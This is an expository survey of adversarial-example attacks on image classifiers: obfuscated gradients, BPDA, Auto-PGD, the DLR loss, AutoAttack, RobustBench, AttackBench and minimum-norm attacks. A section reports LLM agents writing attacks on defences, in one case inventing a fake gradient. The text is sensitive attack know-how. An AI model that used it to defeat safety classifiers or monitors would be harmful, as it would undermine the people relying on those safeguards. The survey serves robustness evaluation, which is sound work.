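Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences whose design always causes gradient masking. They traced this effect, which they called obfuscated gradients, to three causes and found a way round each.

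| What is wrong with the gradient | Typical cause | How the attacker gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing or incorrect | A processing step with jumps, such as JPEG compression | Run the real defence forwards, but use a smooth stand-in for that step on the backward pass |
| It changes at random | Random resizing of the input, or random deletion of units | Average the gradient over many random draws |
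| It vanishes or explodes | A long loop that cleans the input before classification | Search only among inputs that the loop would leave unchanged |

The smooth stand-in has the name Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA, and the averaging is Expectation over Transformation.

Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, all presented as robust to white-box attacks but without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, within the perturbation budgets the designers had set.

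One of the six, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the pixel to 0.69 leaves the code unchanged, and raising it to 0.71 switches on the seventh digit. The code's slope is zero except at the jumps, where it is undefined, so no gradient reaches the pixels. Its designers wanted to disrupt the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. They built an attack for these discrete codes, used it for adversarial training, and measured 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 0.031.

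One of their own results should have raised doubts, because an attack made without access to the model did better than the white-box attack. It used adversarial images made on a different network and lowered the accuracy to 67%.

Athalye and colleagues kept the true encoding on the forward pass, but on the backward pass they replaced each jump with a ramp that starts to rise when the pixel passes that level. A pixel at 0.66 has passed six levels, so six ramps have a slope of 1 and carry some gradient back to it. The gradient is inexact but good enough over many steps. Without adversarial training, the encoded network's accuracy was 50% under its designers' attack and 0% under this one. With adversarial training, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%. Ordinary adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%, so the encoding had made the network less robust, because it had learned to resist only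 the weak attack its designers trained it on.

Another defence enlarged each ImageNet photograph to a random size and added random zero padding. Its designers' strongest attack covered a small fixed set of these transformations and reduced accuracy to 32.8%. They dismissed an attack on the full range as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients over randomly drawn transformations and reduced accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model erred in all ten trials.

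Defense-GAN was the defence that Athalye and colleagues only partly broke. It replaces a handwritten digit with a similar image from a generative network before classifying it. Their attack succeeded on 45% of digits. They also found adversarial digits among the generative network's own outputs, which a perfect version of the defence would pass through unaltered. The defence's imperfect search for a replacement protected the remaining digits.

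The two defences without obfuscated gradients were adversarial training and a variant of it. The variant's designers had already tested it with a strong attack and reported 16% accuracy at a budget of 0.015. Athalye and colleagues measured 15%.

After 2018, more designers tried adaptive attacks on their own defences. An attacker builds an adaptive attack after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 defences from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, whose designers had tried adaptive attacks. They defeated all 13. No single strategy would have worked on every defence, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

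### Auto-PGD

In the same year, Croce and Hein set out to automate as much of the evaluation as they could. They started with PGD's step size. Their version, Auto-PGD, begins with large steps that explore the whole permitted region and moves to smaller ones when progress slows:

1. Take an ordinary PGD step from the current point xₖ and project the result into the budget, which gives a proposed point z. The first step size is 2ε, enough to cross the permitted range from one edge to the other.
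2. Add momentum. The new point is Π(xₖ + 0.75(z − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)), a mixture of the proposed move and the previous one.
3. Remember the point with the highest loss so far.
4. At each checkpoint, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if the last checkpoint left the step size alone and the best loss has not improved since.
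5. After halving, return to the best point and continue from there.

In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At least 17 of the first 22 steps must raise the loss for the attack to keep its initial step size. The intervals shorten because small steps usually raise the loss, though only by a little, and the attack can check on them more often. If the attack halves its step size at every checkpoint, the final step size is 1/128 of the perturbation budget. The user chooses only the number of iterations, and the checkpoints scale with it, so in a run of 1,000 iterations the first checkpoint comes after iteration 220.

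Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 networks trained for L∞ robustness. With cross-entropy as the loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. The average gain was small, with a mean robust accuracy of 54.0% under Auto-PGD and 54.8% under the strongest PGD version. Most of the networks on which Auto-PGD lost had masked gradients, and on these a very large step of 2ε worked best. PGD with such steps is close to a random search weakly guided by the gradient, which may suit a model whose gradients are unreliable.

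### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

The choice of loss mattered more. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 100 doesn't change which one is largest, so the network's decisions stay the same, but it can reduce the cross-entropy gradient to zero. This effect had hidden the weakness of defensive distillation.

Croce and Hein proposed a loss that such a multiplication cannot affect, the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

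DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the logit of the correct class and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. The numerator is the familiar margin. Multiplying the logits by any positive number multiplies numerator and denominator equally, so the ratio stays the same. Adding a constant to every logit changes neither.

The table uses an example image whose logits are 5 for the correct class, 3 for the runner-up and 1 for a third class. It shows how fast each loss rises with the runner-up's unscaled logit when the network multiplies all its logits by a constant.

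| Logits | Slope of cross-entropy | DLR loss | Slope of DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1 | 0.117 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 50, 30, 10 | 0.00000002 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 500, 300, 100 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

For cross-entropy, the slope is the runner-up's probability times the multiplier. In the last row, that probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero. PGD steps according to the sign of the slope, which is then also zero, so it stays at its starting point.

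The same thing happened with a published CIFAR-10 defence that had a clean accuracy of 81.3%. Almost every entry of its cross-entropy gradient was zero, and Auto-PGD with that loss reduced accuracy only to 79.7%, compared with 41.2% using the DLR loss. PGD on cross-entropy also became much more effective when Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant before attacking.

The Carlini-Wagner margin uses no probabilities, so it avoids most of this problem. In the table's example it would be −2, −20 and −200, and the sign of its gradient would not change. It still depends on the scale, and Croce and Hein note that an extreme enough rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. In their tests, the margin was up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single network and never more than 5 points better.

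Under Auto-PGD, mean robust accuracy over the 43 networks was 54.0% with the cross-entropy loss, 49.5% with the margin loss and 48.5% with the DLR loss. Switching from cross-entropy to DLR lowered the estimate by about 5.5 points, several times the reduction from the automatic step size.

DLR needs at least three classes. The targeted version, which replaces the largest other logit with the logit of a chosen class and adjusts the denominator, needs at least four. Neither works on a two-class classifier, such as one that separates normal heartbeats from abnormal ones.

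### Assembling the four attacks

Two runs of PGD, even with different losses, tend to fail on the same models, so Croce and Hein added two existing attacks that work differently.

FAB (fast adaptive boundary) is a minimum-norm attack. Like DeepFool, it repeatedly approximates the decision boundary as flat and moves to it, but it also pulls each new point back towards the original image to keep the perturbation small. Rescaling the logits does not affect it in principle, because the distance to the flat boundary is a difference of logits divided by the size of that difference's gradient, and rescaling multiplies both by the same factor. The untargeted version needs a gradient for every class, which takes too much computation on ImageNet. AutoAttack uses a targeted version that considers one wrong class at a time.

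Square Attack uses no gradients, so it serves as the ensemble's safeguard against gradient masking. It changes randomly placed square patches of the image and keeps only the changes that bring the model closer to an error.

The complete ensemble has the following parts:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, untargeted, 100 iterations.
- Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, 100 iterations against each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
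- Targeted FAB, 100 iterations against each of the same nine classes.
- Square Attack, 5,000 forward passes.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. For such an image, the two Auto-PGD attacks together use 2,000 queries, FAB uses at least 1,800 and Square uses 5,000, for a total of at least 8,800.

The targeted form of Auto-PGD with DLR takes a lot of computation, but it beat five untargeted restarts on 35 of 36 networks across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with a hundred classes) and ImageNet. For one defence, it reduced robust accuracy from 48.4% to 35.9%. On MNIST, the untargeted form usually did better than the targeted form, but Square outperformed both.

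### What the re-test found

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components, most of them from recent conference papers, and compared each network's robust accuracy with the figure its designers had published. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower for 48 of the networks, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and by more than 30 points for 8.

The median drop across the 49 was 3.9 points, so most designers had overestimated robustness only slightly, but a minority had published figures that were badly wrong. The one network whose accuracy did not drop had a published figure of 52.81% and scored 52.84% under AutoAttack. Its designers had tested it with 180 restarts of 200 PGD iterations, or 72,000 queries per image.

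The results for six of the networks show why the ensemble needs different kinds of attack. The figures are robust accuracy in per cent, under an L∞ budget of about 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST. "Level-set training" is the defence with the vanishing cross-entropy gradient.

| Defence | Published | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
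| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 47.0 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Adversarial training, MNIST | 89.6 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 93.7 | 88.6 | 88.5 |
| Level-set training, CIFAR-10 | 43.2 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 |
| Bilateral adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 66.9 | 69.6 | 29.7 | 29.1 | 66.8 | 26.9 |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 52.4 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |
| Replacement for the softmax loss, CIFAR-10 | 31.4 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 |

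The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the strongest activations in each layer, so its output jumps as the input changes. Square, which needs no gradient, found the most adversarial images for this network, while FAB found none. The last network kept nearly 90% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but two other attacks reduced its accuracy to zero.

Auto-PGD with DLR was the most dependable single attack. Its result was never more than 12 points above the best attack's result on the same network, while each of the other attacks was more than 55 points above the best at least once.

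On MNIST, Square matched or beat every other attack on all nine networks. Square does not use gradients, so where it leads, this suggests some gradient masking, though its lead on the adversarially trained MNIST network was only two points. This does not contradict Mądry and colleagues' conjecture about PGD, which concerned only attacks that rely on gradients.

Croce and Hein also evaluated randomised defences, averaging 20 gradients at each Auto-PGD step. They left out FAB for most of these defences because it returns points so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can undo the misclassification. In all nine evaluations, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the designers had published, by more than 10 percentage points in seven of them.

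The re-tested networks were not a random sample of published defences, because some researchers did not answer Croce and Hein's requests or could not supply a model. If designers of weak defences were less willing to share them, published defences as a whole were weaker than the results suggest. Some of the published figures also covered only part of a test set.

### RobustBench

The leaderboard RobustBench, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues started in 2020, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. It ranks models at fixed perturbation budgets, such as 8/255 under L∞ on CIFAR-10. It excludes models whose input gradients are generally zero (such as those that use thermometer encoding), models with random components (such as random resizing), and models that run an optimisation loop for each input (such as Defense-GAN). These exclusions roughly correspond to the three causes of obfuscated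 gradients.

Because of these exclusions, the ranking consists mostly of adversarially trained networks, for which AutoAttack is most trustworthy. In the 2020 re-test, the best CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 kept 59.5% accuracy, using extra training data. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

Progress has been steady, but on a narrow problem. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists the remaining drawbacks of adversarial training: it scales poorly with model size, lowers accuracy on clean images and does not carry over to other kinds of perturbation. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, a survey and testing toolkit, cites a benchmark that ran nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths on 16 models. When the benchmark counted only the most damaging attack, the models did worse than random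 guessing.

### Can a fixed test replace an adaptive one?

If Tramèr and colleagues are right that every defence needs its own attack, a fixed ensemble will sometimes overestimate a defence's robustness. This happened in the paper that introduced AutoAttack. The k-winners-take-all network had 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, but when Croce and Hein gave Square twice as many queries and ten restarts, accuracy fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

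Later work has found more such cases. According to Talluri, a method called Margin Decomposition did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences, and TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some training settings. RobustBench's three exclusion rules would not exclude a TRADES network, even if its gradients were masked.

Tests of newer defences have also repeated old mistakes. In 2018, PixelDefend used a generative model to clean each image before classification. Its designers measured 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but they thought it impractical to compute gradients through the cleaning process. Athalye and colleagues used a stand-in for that process on the backward pass and reduced accuracy to 9%. Diffusion purification also cleans images, using a newer kind of generative model. Talluri describes how its apparent robustness collapsed once researchers computed the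 gradients correctly and sampled enough of its random draws.

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence, not a final one. It lets readers compare two papers without wondering whose PGD was better tuned. A low score is conclusive, so a defence that fails needs no further study, but a high score is reliable only to the extent that the attacks in the ensemble suit the defence.

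AutoAttack's estimate can be close to the true robust accuracy. The most resistant MNIST network in the re-test had a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. AutoAttack measured 93.96%, so it overestimated robust accuracy by at most 0.64 percentage points. But this network was trained to make such a proof possible, and AutoAttack may be less accurate on others.

Some designers of defences now build adaptive attacks that include AutoAttack. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, adds a module to an adversarially trained network that classifies an image by the distance between its internal features and a typical example of each class. The module computes some of these examples from the network's provisional answers, so a small change in the input can change them abruptly. Wang acknowledges that standard gradient attacks fail for this reason and that a naive test would give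 false assurance. Wang proposes using AutoAttack and other tools to attack several substitute models, including the original network without the module. This is more careful than what most of the 2018 designers did, but it is still an adaptive test by the defence's own designer, as were the 13 that Tramèr and colleagues found incomplete.

### Diagnosing a failed attack

An evaluator who gets a high score can also examine the attack itself for signs of failure. Pintor and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned this into a set of automatic checks, each with a suggested repair. They test for six conditions:

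- The gradient is zero or unavailable.
- The model's predictions change from one run to the next.
- The attack passed through an adversarial input but returned a later point that the model classifies correctly.
- The loss was still rising when the attack stopped.
- The attack fooled a substitute model but not the defended one.
- The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation.

The third condition is an ordinary programming error that makes a model look more robust than the attack's own record shows. Auto-PGD avoids much of this problem by keeping the best point it visits. If none of the six conditions holds, the evaluator has ruled out some known causes of failure, but the attack may still have stopped at a poor local maximum.

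*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) tested whether a model's robustness can be inferred from the path that PGD takes. The test used a small network and Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale images of clothing. One version of the network was trained normally, and two were trained adversarially with L∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. The attack was 20-step PGD with three restarts.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at budget 0.1 | Accuracy at budget 0.2 |
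|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial, 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

Durgule then recorded the loss at every step for 3,000 correctly classified images per network. The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves, with final losses of 0.388 and 0.440, but their accuracies at a budget of 0.2 differed by 60 percentage points. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably indicate robustness.

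The comparison does not support that conclusion, because it mixes two budgets. The loss curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, where the two networks have nearly equal accuracy, so the curves should be similar. A fair test would also record the curves at 0.2 and check whether they differ.

Durgule's more useful result concerns how closely the gradients at successive steps point the same way, on a scale where 1 means identical directions. At the first step, the average was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2. Both measurements used a budget of 0.1, at which the networks are about equally robust. In this small experiment, therefore, the steadiness of the gradients did not indicate how robust a network was.

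Durgule found that the attack step at which the model first misclassifies each image separates the networks best. This measure is close to robust accuracy, since the images the model never misclassifies during the attack count as robust.

### AI agents as attackers

Writing an adaptive attack takes an expert, and there are far more defences than experts willing to break them. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do the work. It narrowed more than 600,000 papers to 211 diverse defences with public code, but most of the code would not run even after hours of effort. The final benchmark has 51 working implementations from 46 papers, plus 24 simplified defences from a Google self-study course on breaking defences.

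An agent receives a defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return perturbed versions of the images. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on them falls below half its accuracy on the clean images. The agent works through four stages, much as a human expert would: run the model, make it differentiable, try FGSM to see whether the gradient helps, and extend FGSM to PGD.

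The results at each stage show where the agents got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real code in the first version of the paper, got 31 of the 51 real defences running and made 22 of them differentiable. FGSM worked on 13 and PGD on 11. In one failure, the model wrapped the awkward part of the defence in a block and made up a gradient for it, the sum of the input pixels. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, an obsolete library, mainly because the models kept calling functions that the library did not contain.

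Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the simplified defences but 13% of the real ones, so messy research code was a large part of the difficulty. Access to the paper describing a defence did not help, and access to a published attack on it made no significant difference.

In the July 2025 conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, a newer model, Claude Opus 4, broke 79% of the simplified defences and 30% of the real ones. The strongest ensemble of agents broke 87% and 37%. Because of their age, these figures are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

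They also leave open whether the agents were adapting their attacks, because a break counts however the agent achieves it, and some defences fall to standard methods or to a search without gradients. In the first version's tests, when PGD had a gradient to follow but following it did not produce a successful attack, Claude 3.7 Sonnet never found the right repair. Tramèr and colleagues had said that no one could automate this part of the work. Agents have since begun to invent attack methods. In *Claudini* (2026), they devised white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing ones.

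## AttackBench: 102 attack implementations under one query limit

AutoAttack combines four attacks, but researchers have proposed many others, and nearly every paper that introduces one reports that it beats earlier attacks. To compare them, Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench, which runs 20 gradient attacks on the same networks with the same query limit. A few optimisation methods scored highest, but an attack's score could fall by more than half from one implementation to another.

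### Why earlier comparisons disagreed

Researchers tested their attacks on different networks and used different measures of success. A success rate at a budget of 8/255 in one paper can't be compared with a median perturbation size in another to determine which attack is stronger.

They also allowed very different amounts of computation. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) compared runs of 100 gradient computations per image with Carlini-Wagner runs that averaged 54,007. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) gave every attack at least 1,000 forward passes but did not count backward passes. Giving every attack the same number of steps would not have equalized computation, because one step of a simple attack takes two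 queries, while an attack that restarts or searches for its own settings can take many more.

The code is another source of disagreement. Most evaluators use an attack from a software library, where someone other than its inventor has often rewritten it. The new version may use different default settings or contain errors.

### How AttackBench runs an attack

Cinà and colleagues collected attacks from six libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, AdvLib, ART, TorchAttacks and DeepRobust) and added the inventors' own code where they could get it. The figure of 102 implementations counts the same code once for each norm: 6 for L0, 21 for L1, 42 for L2 and 33 for L∞. All 102 ran on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, Cinà and colleagues left out some that had done badly, which reduced the number to 35. (The runs they itemise add up to 650, although both the paper and AttackBench's website give a total of 815.)

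Of the five CIFAR-10 networks, one has no defence, two are adversarially trained, one has a certified defence, and one is the k-winners-take-all network, whose masked gradients made FAB fail in the AutoAttack re-test. Of the four ImageNet networks, one has no defence and three are adversarially trained. Every attack on a CIFAR-10 network used all 10,000 test images, and every attack on an ImageNet network used 5,000 images.

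Each attack may use up to 2,000 queries per image. A wrapper around the network counts forward and backward passes without changing the attack's code. After the limit, the wrapper returns the correct class and a gradient of zero, so the attack can keep running but gets no new information.

The wrapper also records the smallest successful perturbation found at any point in the run, even if the attack would return a later and worse one. AttackBench therefore rates an attack on the best perturbation it finds, so someone who uses the same library directly may get a worse result.

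For fixed-budget attacks such as PGD, AttackBench uses a line search to find a perturbation budget for each image. It doubles the budget after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one budget that fails and one that succeeds. It then narrows the interval between them.

Suppose the smallest L∞ perturbation that makes a network misclassify an input is 4.7/255. In units of 1/255, the search tries 1, 2, 4 and 8, then 6, 5, 4.5, 4.75, 4.625 and 4.6875. A perfect attack would end with 4.75/255, about 1% above the true minimum. These ten runs share the 2,000 queries, so each has about 100 steps, while a minimum-norm attack can spend 1,000 steps on a single run.

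Cinà and colleagues kept the default settings of every attack except Carlini-Wagner. They shortened its search to fit the query limit, because most versions take 10,000 steps for each value of the constant c.

### DDN and FMN: adjusting the length of the perturbation

The Carlini-Wagner attack uses most of its queries to find c, which sets the balance between causing an error and keeping the perturbation small. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues recorded the best c for a set of MNIST images and found values from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a 65,536-fold range. Their own attack, DDN (decoupled direction and norm), does not need c. The gradient decides the direction of the perturbation, and a simple rule decides its L2 length:

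1. Start at the original image with a length ε of 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, rescale it to length 1, and take a step of size α along it.
3. If the image before this step already fooled the network, reduce ε by 5%. Otherwise, increase ε by 5%.
4. Rescale the perturbation to length ε and clip the pixels to their valid range.
5. Repeat from step 2 while α shrinks from 1 to 0.01, then return the smallest perturbation that fooled the network.

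Rony and colleagues chose 5% so that 100 successive reductions would bring ε down to about 0.006, close to the smallest change an 8-bit image can represent. Near the decision boundary, ε alternately grows and shrinks. A 5% increase followed by a 5% decrease multiplies ε by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so the perturbation still shrinks slightly with each pair of steps.

The table gives the average L2 perturbation on 1,000 images from each dataset, for networks without a defence.

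| Dataset | Carlini-Wagner | Its gradient computations | DDN, 100 steps | DDN, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.396 | 54,007 | 1.456 | 1.424 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.154 | 36,009 | 0.150 | 0.148 |
| ImageNet | 0.469 | 21,309 | 0.383 | 0.362 |

On ImageNet, the Carlini-Wagner attack took more than 35 hours, while DDN with 100 steps took less than ten minutes but failed on 0.4% of the images. DeepFool's median perturbation on ImageNet was smaller than that of DDN with 1,000 steps (0.266 versus 0.319), but DeepFool failed on 1.5% of the images. DeepFool did much worse on an adversarially trained MNIST network, where its average perturbation was 4.96 and DDN's was 1.84.

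DDN works only in L2. Under norms that favour a few large changes, rescaling the perturbation to an exact length at every step hinders the search. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues therefore designed FMN (fast minimum-norm), which works in L0, L1, L2 and L∞. It treats ε as an upper limit and projects the perturbation back only when it is too large. It also replaces cross-entropy with the logit margin, and sets ε in one of three ways:

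- Until the attack first fools the network, ε is the current size of the perturbation plus an estimate of the remaining distance. The estimate is DeepFool's formula, the margin divided by the dual norm of its gradient.
- If the current image fools the network, ε shrinks by a fraction γ. It may never exceed the smallest successful perturbation so far.
- If an earlier image fooled the network but the current one does not, ε grows by the fraction γ.

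For the linear classifier in the opening section, with a score of 0.8 and weights (2, −1, 1), the first rule gives the exact answer under L∞, 0.8 / 4 = 0.2. On a deep network, it gives a reasonable starting value, so the user does not have to supply one. Both γ and the size of the gradient steps shrink during the run, which damps the oscillation around the boundary. For L0, the projection keeps the ε largest changes and sets the rest to zero.

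### σ-zero: a smooth stand-in for L0

L0 is the hardest of the four norms for gradient methods. It counts the changed values, and making a change slightly larger or smaller leaves the count the same, so the count gives gradient descent nothing to follow. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replaced the count with the sum, over all values in the input, of

x² / (x² + σ),

where x is the change to one value and σ is 0.001. The table compares this formula with the true count for changes of different sizes.

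| Change to one value | True count | Smooth count | Slope of the smooth count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.09 | 16.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 | 1.65 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.996 | 0.016 |

The smooth count rises steeply for small changes and is almost flat for large ones. Gradient descent on it therefore pushes small changes towards zero and barely affects large ones, as a sparse attack should.

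The attack minimises this smooth count, divided by the number of values in the input, plus a loss based on the logit margin. The loss is at least 1 while the network classifies the input correctly and 0 once it misclassifies it. After that, the attack only has to reduce the count, so σ-zero needs no constant c either.

Gradient descent alone rarely brings a change to exactly zero. When Cinà and colleagues tested the parts of the attack separately, the smooth count alone led to small changes in every input value. After each step, σ-zero therefore deletes every change smaller than a threshold τ, which starts at 0.3. τ rises when the image fools the network, so that more changes are deleted, and falls when it doesn't. DDN and FMN adjust ε in a similar way, based on whether the image fools the network.

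On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the median perturbation changed 11 of an image's 3,072 values with σ-zero, 16 with the Brendel-Bethge attack and 26 with FMN. These figures count the three colour values of a pixel separately, whereas Carlini and Wagner counted pixels. On a robust ImageNet network, the median was 13 with σ-zero and 14 with Brendel-Bethge, but σ-zero took 2.8 seconds per image and Brendel-Bethge took 205.

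Fixed-budget attacks came closer to σ-zero on some networks. Sparse-PGD, a version of PGD for the L0 norm, did slightly better than σ-zero on one CIFAR-10 network. With a budget of 24 pixels on an MNIST network, a random search that uses no gradients succeeded on 98.9% of images, compared with 98.1% for σ-zero.

### PDPGD and ALMA: adjusting the penalty during the search

Another way to avoid a long search for c is to keep the penalty but change its weight at every step. *PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) describes this as a game between two players. One player changes the perturbation to reduce the sum of its size and the weighted penalty, and the other changes the weight to maximise that sum. The weight therefore rises as long as the network still classifies the image correctly. Both players move in every iteration, whereas the Carlini-Wagner attack completes a full optimisation before trying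 another c.

The name stands for primal-dual proximal gradient descent. The perturbation is the primal variable and the weight is the dual one. A proximal step is a standard way to minimise a function with sharp corners, such as the L1 norm. For L1, it moves each element of the perturbation towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero, so small elements become zero.

*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) adapts the augmented Lagrangian method, which is well established in other kinds of optimisation. The textbook version approximately solves the problem with a fixed penalty, updates the penalty, and repeats. This was too slow for attacks that run for only a few hundred steps, so the paper's attack, ALMA, updates the perturbation and the penalty together.

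At first the penalty's weight jumped up and down, and each jump enlarged the perturbation. Rony, Granger and colleagues smoothed the weight by keeping 90% of the old value and adding 10% of the new one at each step. On one MNIST image, the final L2 perturbation fell from 2.13 to 1.71.

ALMA can minimise distances other than norms if they have a usable gradient, whereas DDN and FMN rely on the geometry of a particular norm. Its inventors tested it on CIEDE2000, which measures how different two colours look to a person, and on LPIPS, which compares two images using the internal features of a neural network.

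### The optimality score

AttackBench compares an attack's robustness curve with the curve of the whole pool. For each image, the pool's distance is the smallest that any attack found. The optimality score is

(ρ·ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ·ε₀ − area under the pool's curve),

where ρ is the network's clean accuracy and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the pool fools the network on every image. Both areas run from a budget of 0 to ε₀. An attack that matches the pool on every image scores 1, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0. Cinà and colleagues average the scores over the networks to rank the attacks.

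Suppose a network classifies three inputs correctly and two attacks find these distances:

| | Attack A | Attack B | Both pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Input 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Input 3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Area up to 0.6 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.367 |
| Score | 0.857 | 0.857 | 1 |

Here ρ is 1 and ε₀ is 0.6. An input counts towards robust accuracy until the budget reaches its distance, so the area is the average distance, with distances above 0.6 counted as 0.6. Both attacks score (0.6 − 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.367), or about 0.857.

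A test at a single budget could favour either attack, depending on the budget chosen. At 0.25, A fools the network on one input and B on none. At 0.35, B succeeds on two and A on one. At 0.45, both succeed on two, and at 0.6, A succeeds on all three while B succeeds on two. Averaging doesn't settle the ranking either, because B has the smaller median and A has the smaller mean.

The score treats all distances above ε₀ the same, so attack B would still get 0.857 if it had failed completely on the third input. The hardest input also has a large influence because it sets ε₀. If both attacks needed 3.0 on a fourth input, A's score would rise to 0.987 and B's to 0.949, even with unchanged results on the other three. An attack can therefore score close to 1 more easily on a network with a few unusually resistant images.

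A score also depends on which other attacks are in the pool. If a third attack needed 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 on the original three inputs, A and B would both drop from 0.857 to 0.75. When someone adds a stronger attack, AttackBench can update every score from stored results without rerunning the old attacks.

### Which attacks came out ahead

These are the three highest-ranked attacks for each norm in the conference version of AttackBench from 2025, with scores as percentages.

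| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero 98.4, FMN 85.3, VFGA 80.2 | σ-zero 99.8, FMN 87.5, VFGA 71.2 |
| L1 | PDPGD 93.2, Auto-PGD 90.9, FMN 90.4 | Auto-PGD 98.0, PDPGD 97.3, targeted Auto-PGD 94.8 |
| L2 | DDN 92.9, Auto-PGD 92.9, targeted Auto-PGD 92.2 | DDN 98.6, targeted Auto-PGD 98.1, BIM 97.3 |
| L∞ | Targeted Auto-PGD 97.6, Auto-PGD 97.5, BIM 94.6 | Targeted Auto-PGD 99.2, PDPGD 98.2, FMN 98.2 |

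In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report that σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and Auto-PGD consistently perform best. Auto-PGD's result is surprising because it is a fixed-budget attack and had to find each distance through the line search.

The lead is large only in L0, where σ-zero is about 12 or 13 points ahead. VFGA, a sparse attack that adds random noise to selected values, used far fewer queries than σ-zero but succeeded on only 63.6% of the ImageNet images.

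Many of the other differences are too small to matter. When Cinà and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images one at a time instead of in batches of 128, Auto-PGD (98.5) and targeted Auto-PGD (97.7) switched order under L∞. On the more recent of the two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the best versions of Auto-PGD, FMN, FAB, BIM and plain PGD all scored between 97.9 and 99.8 under L∞. This fits Mądry and colleagues' conjecture about PGD.

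Matyasko and Chau, who invented PDPGD, reported that it beat the best existing attacks in all four norms. In AttackBench, however, it ranked first in L1 on CIFAR-10 but scored only 39.3 in L0. A possible explanation, given in the σ-zero paper, is that PDPGD minimises a substitute for L0 that does not bring the smallest changes exactly to zero, so they still count towards L0.

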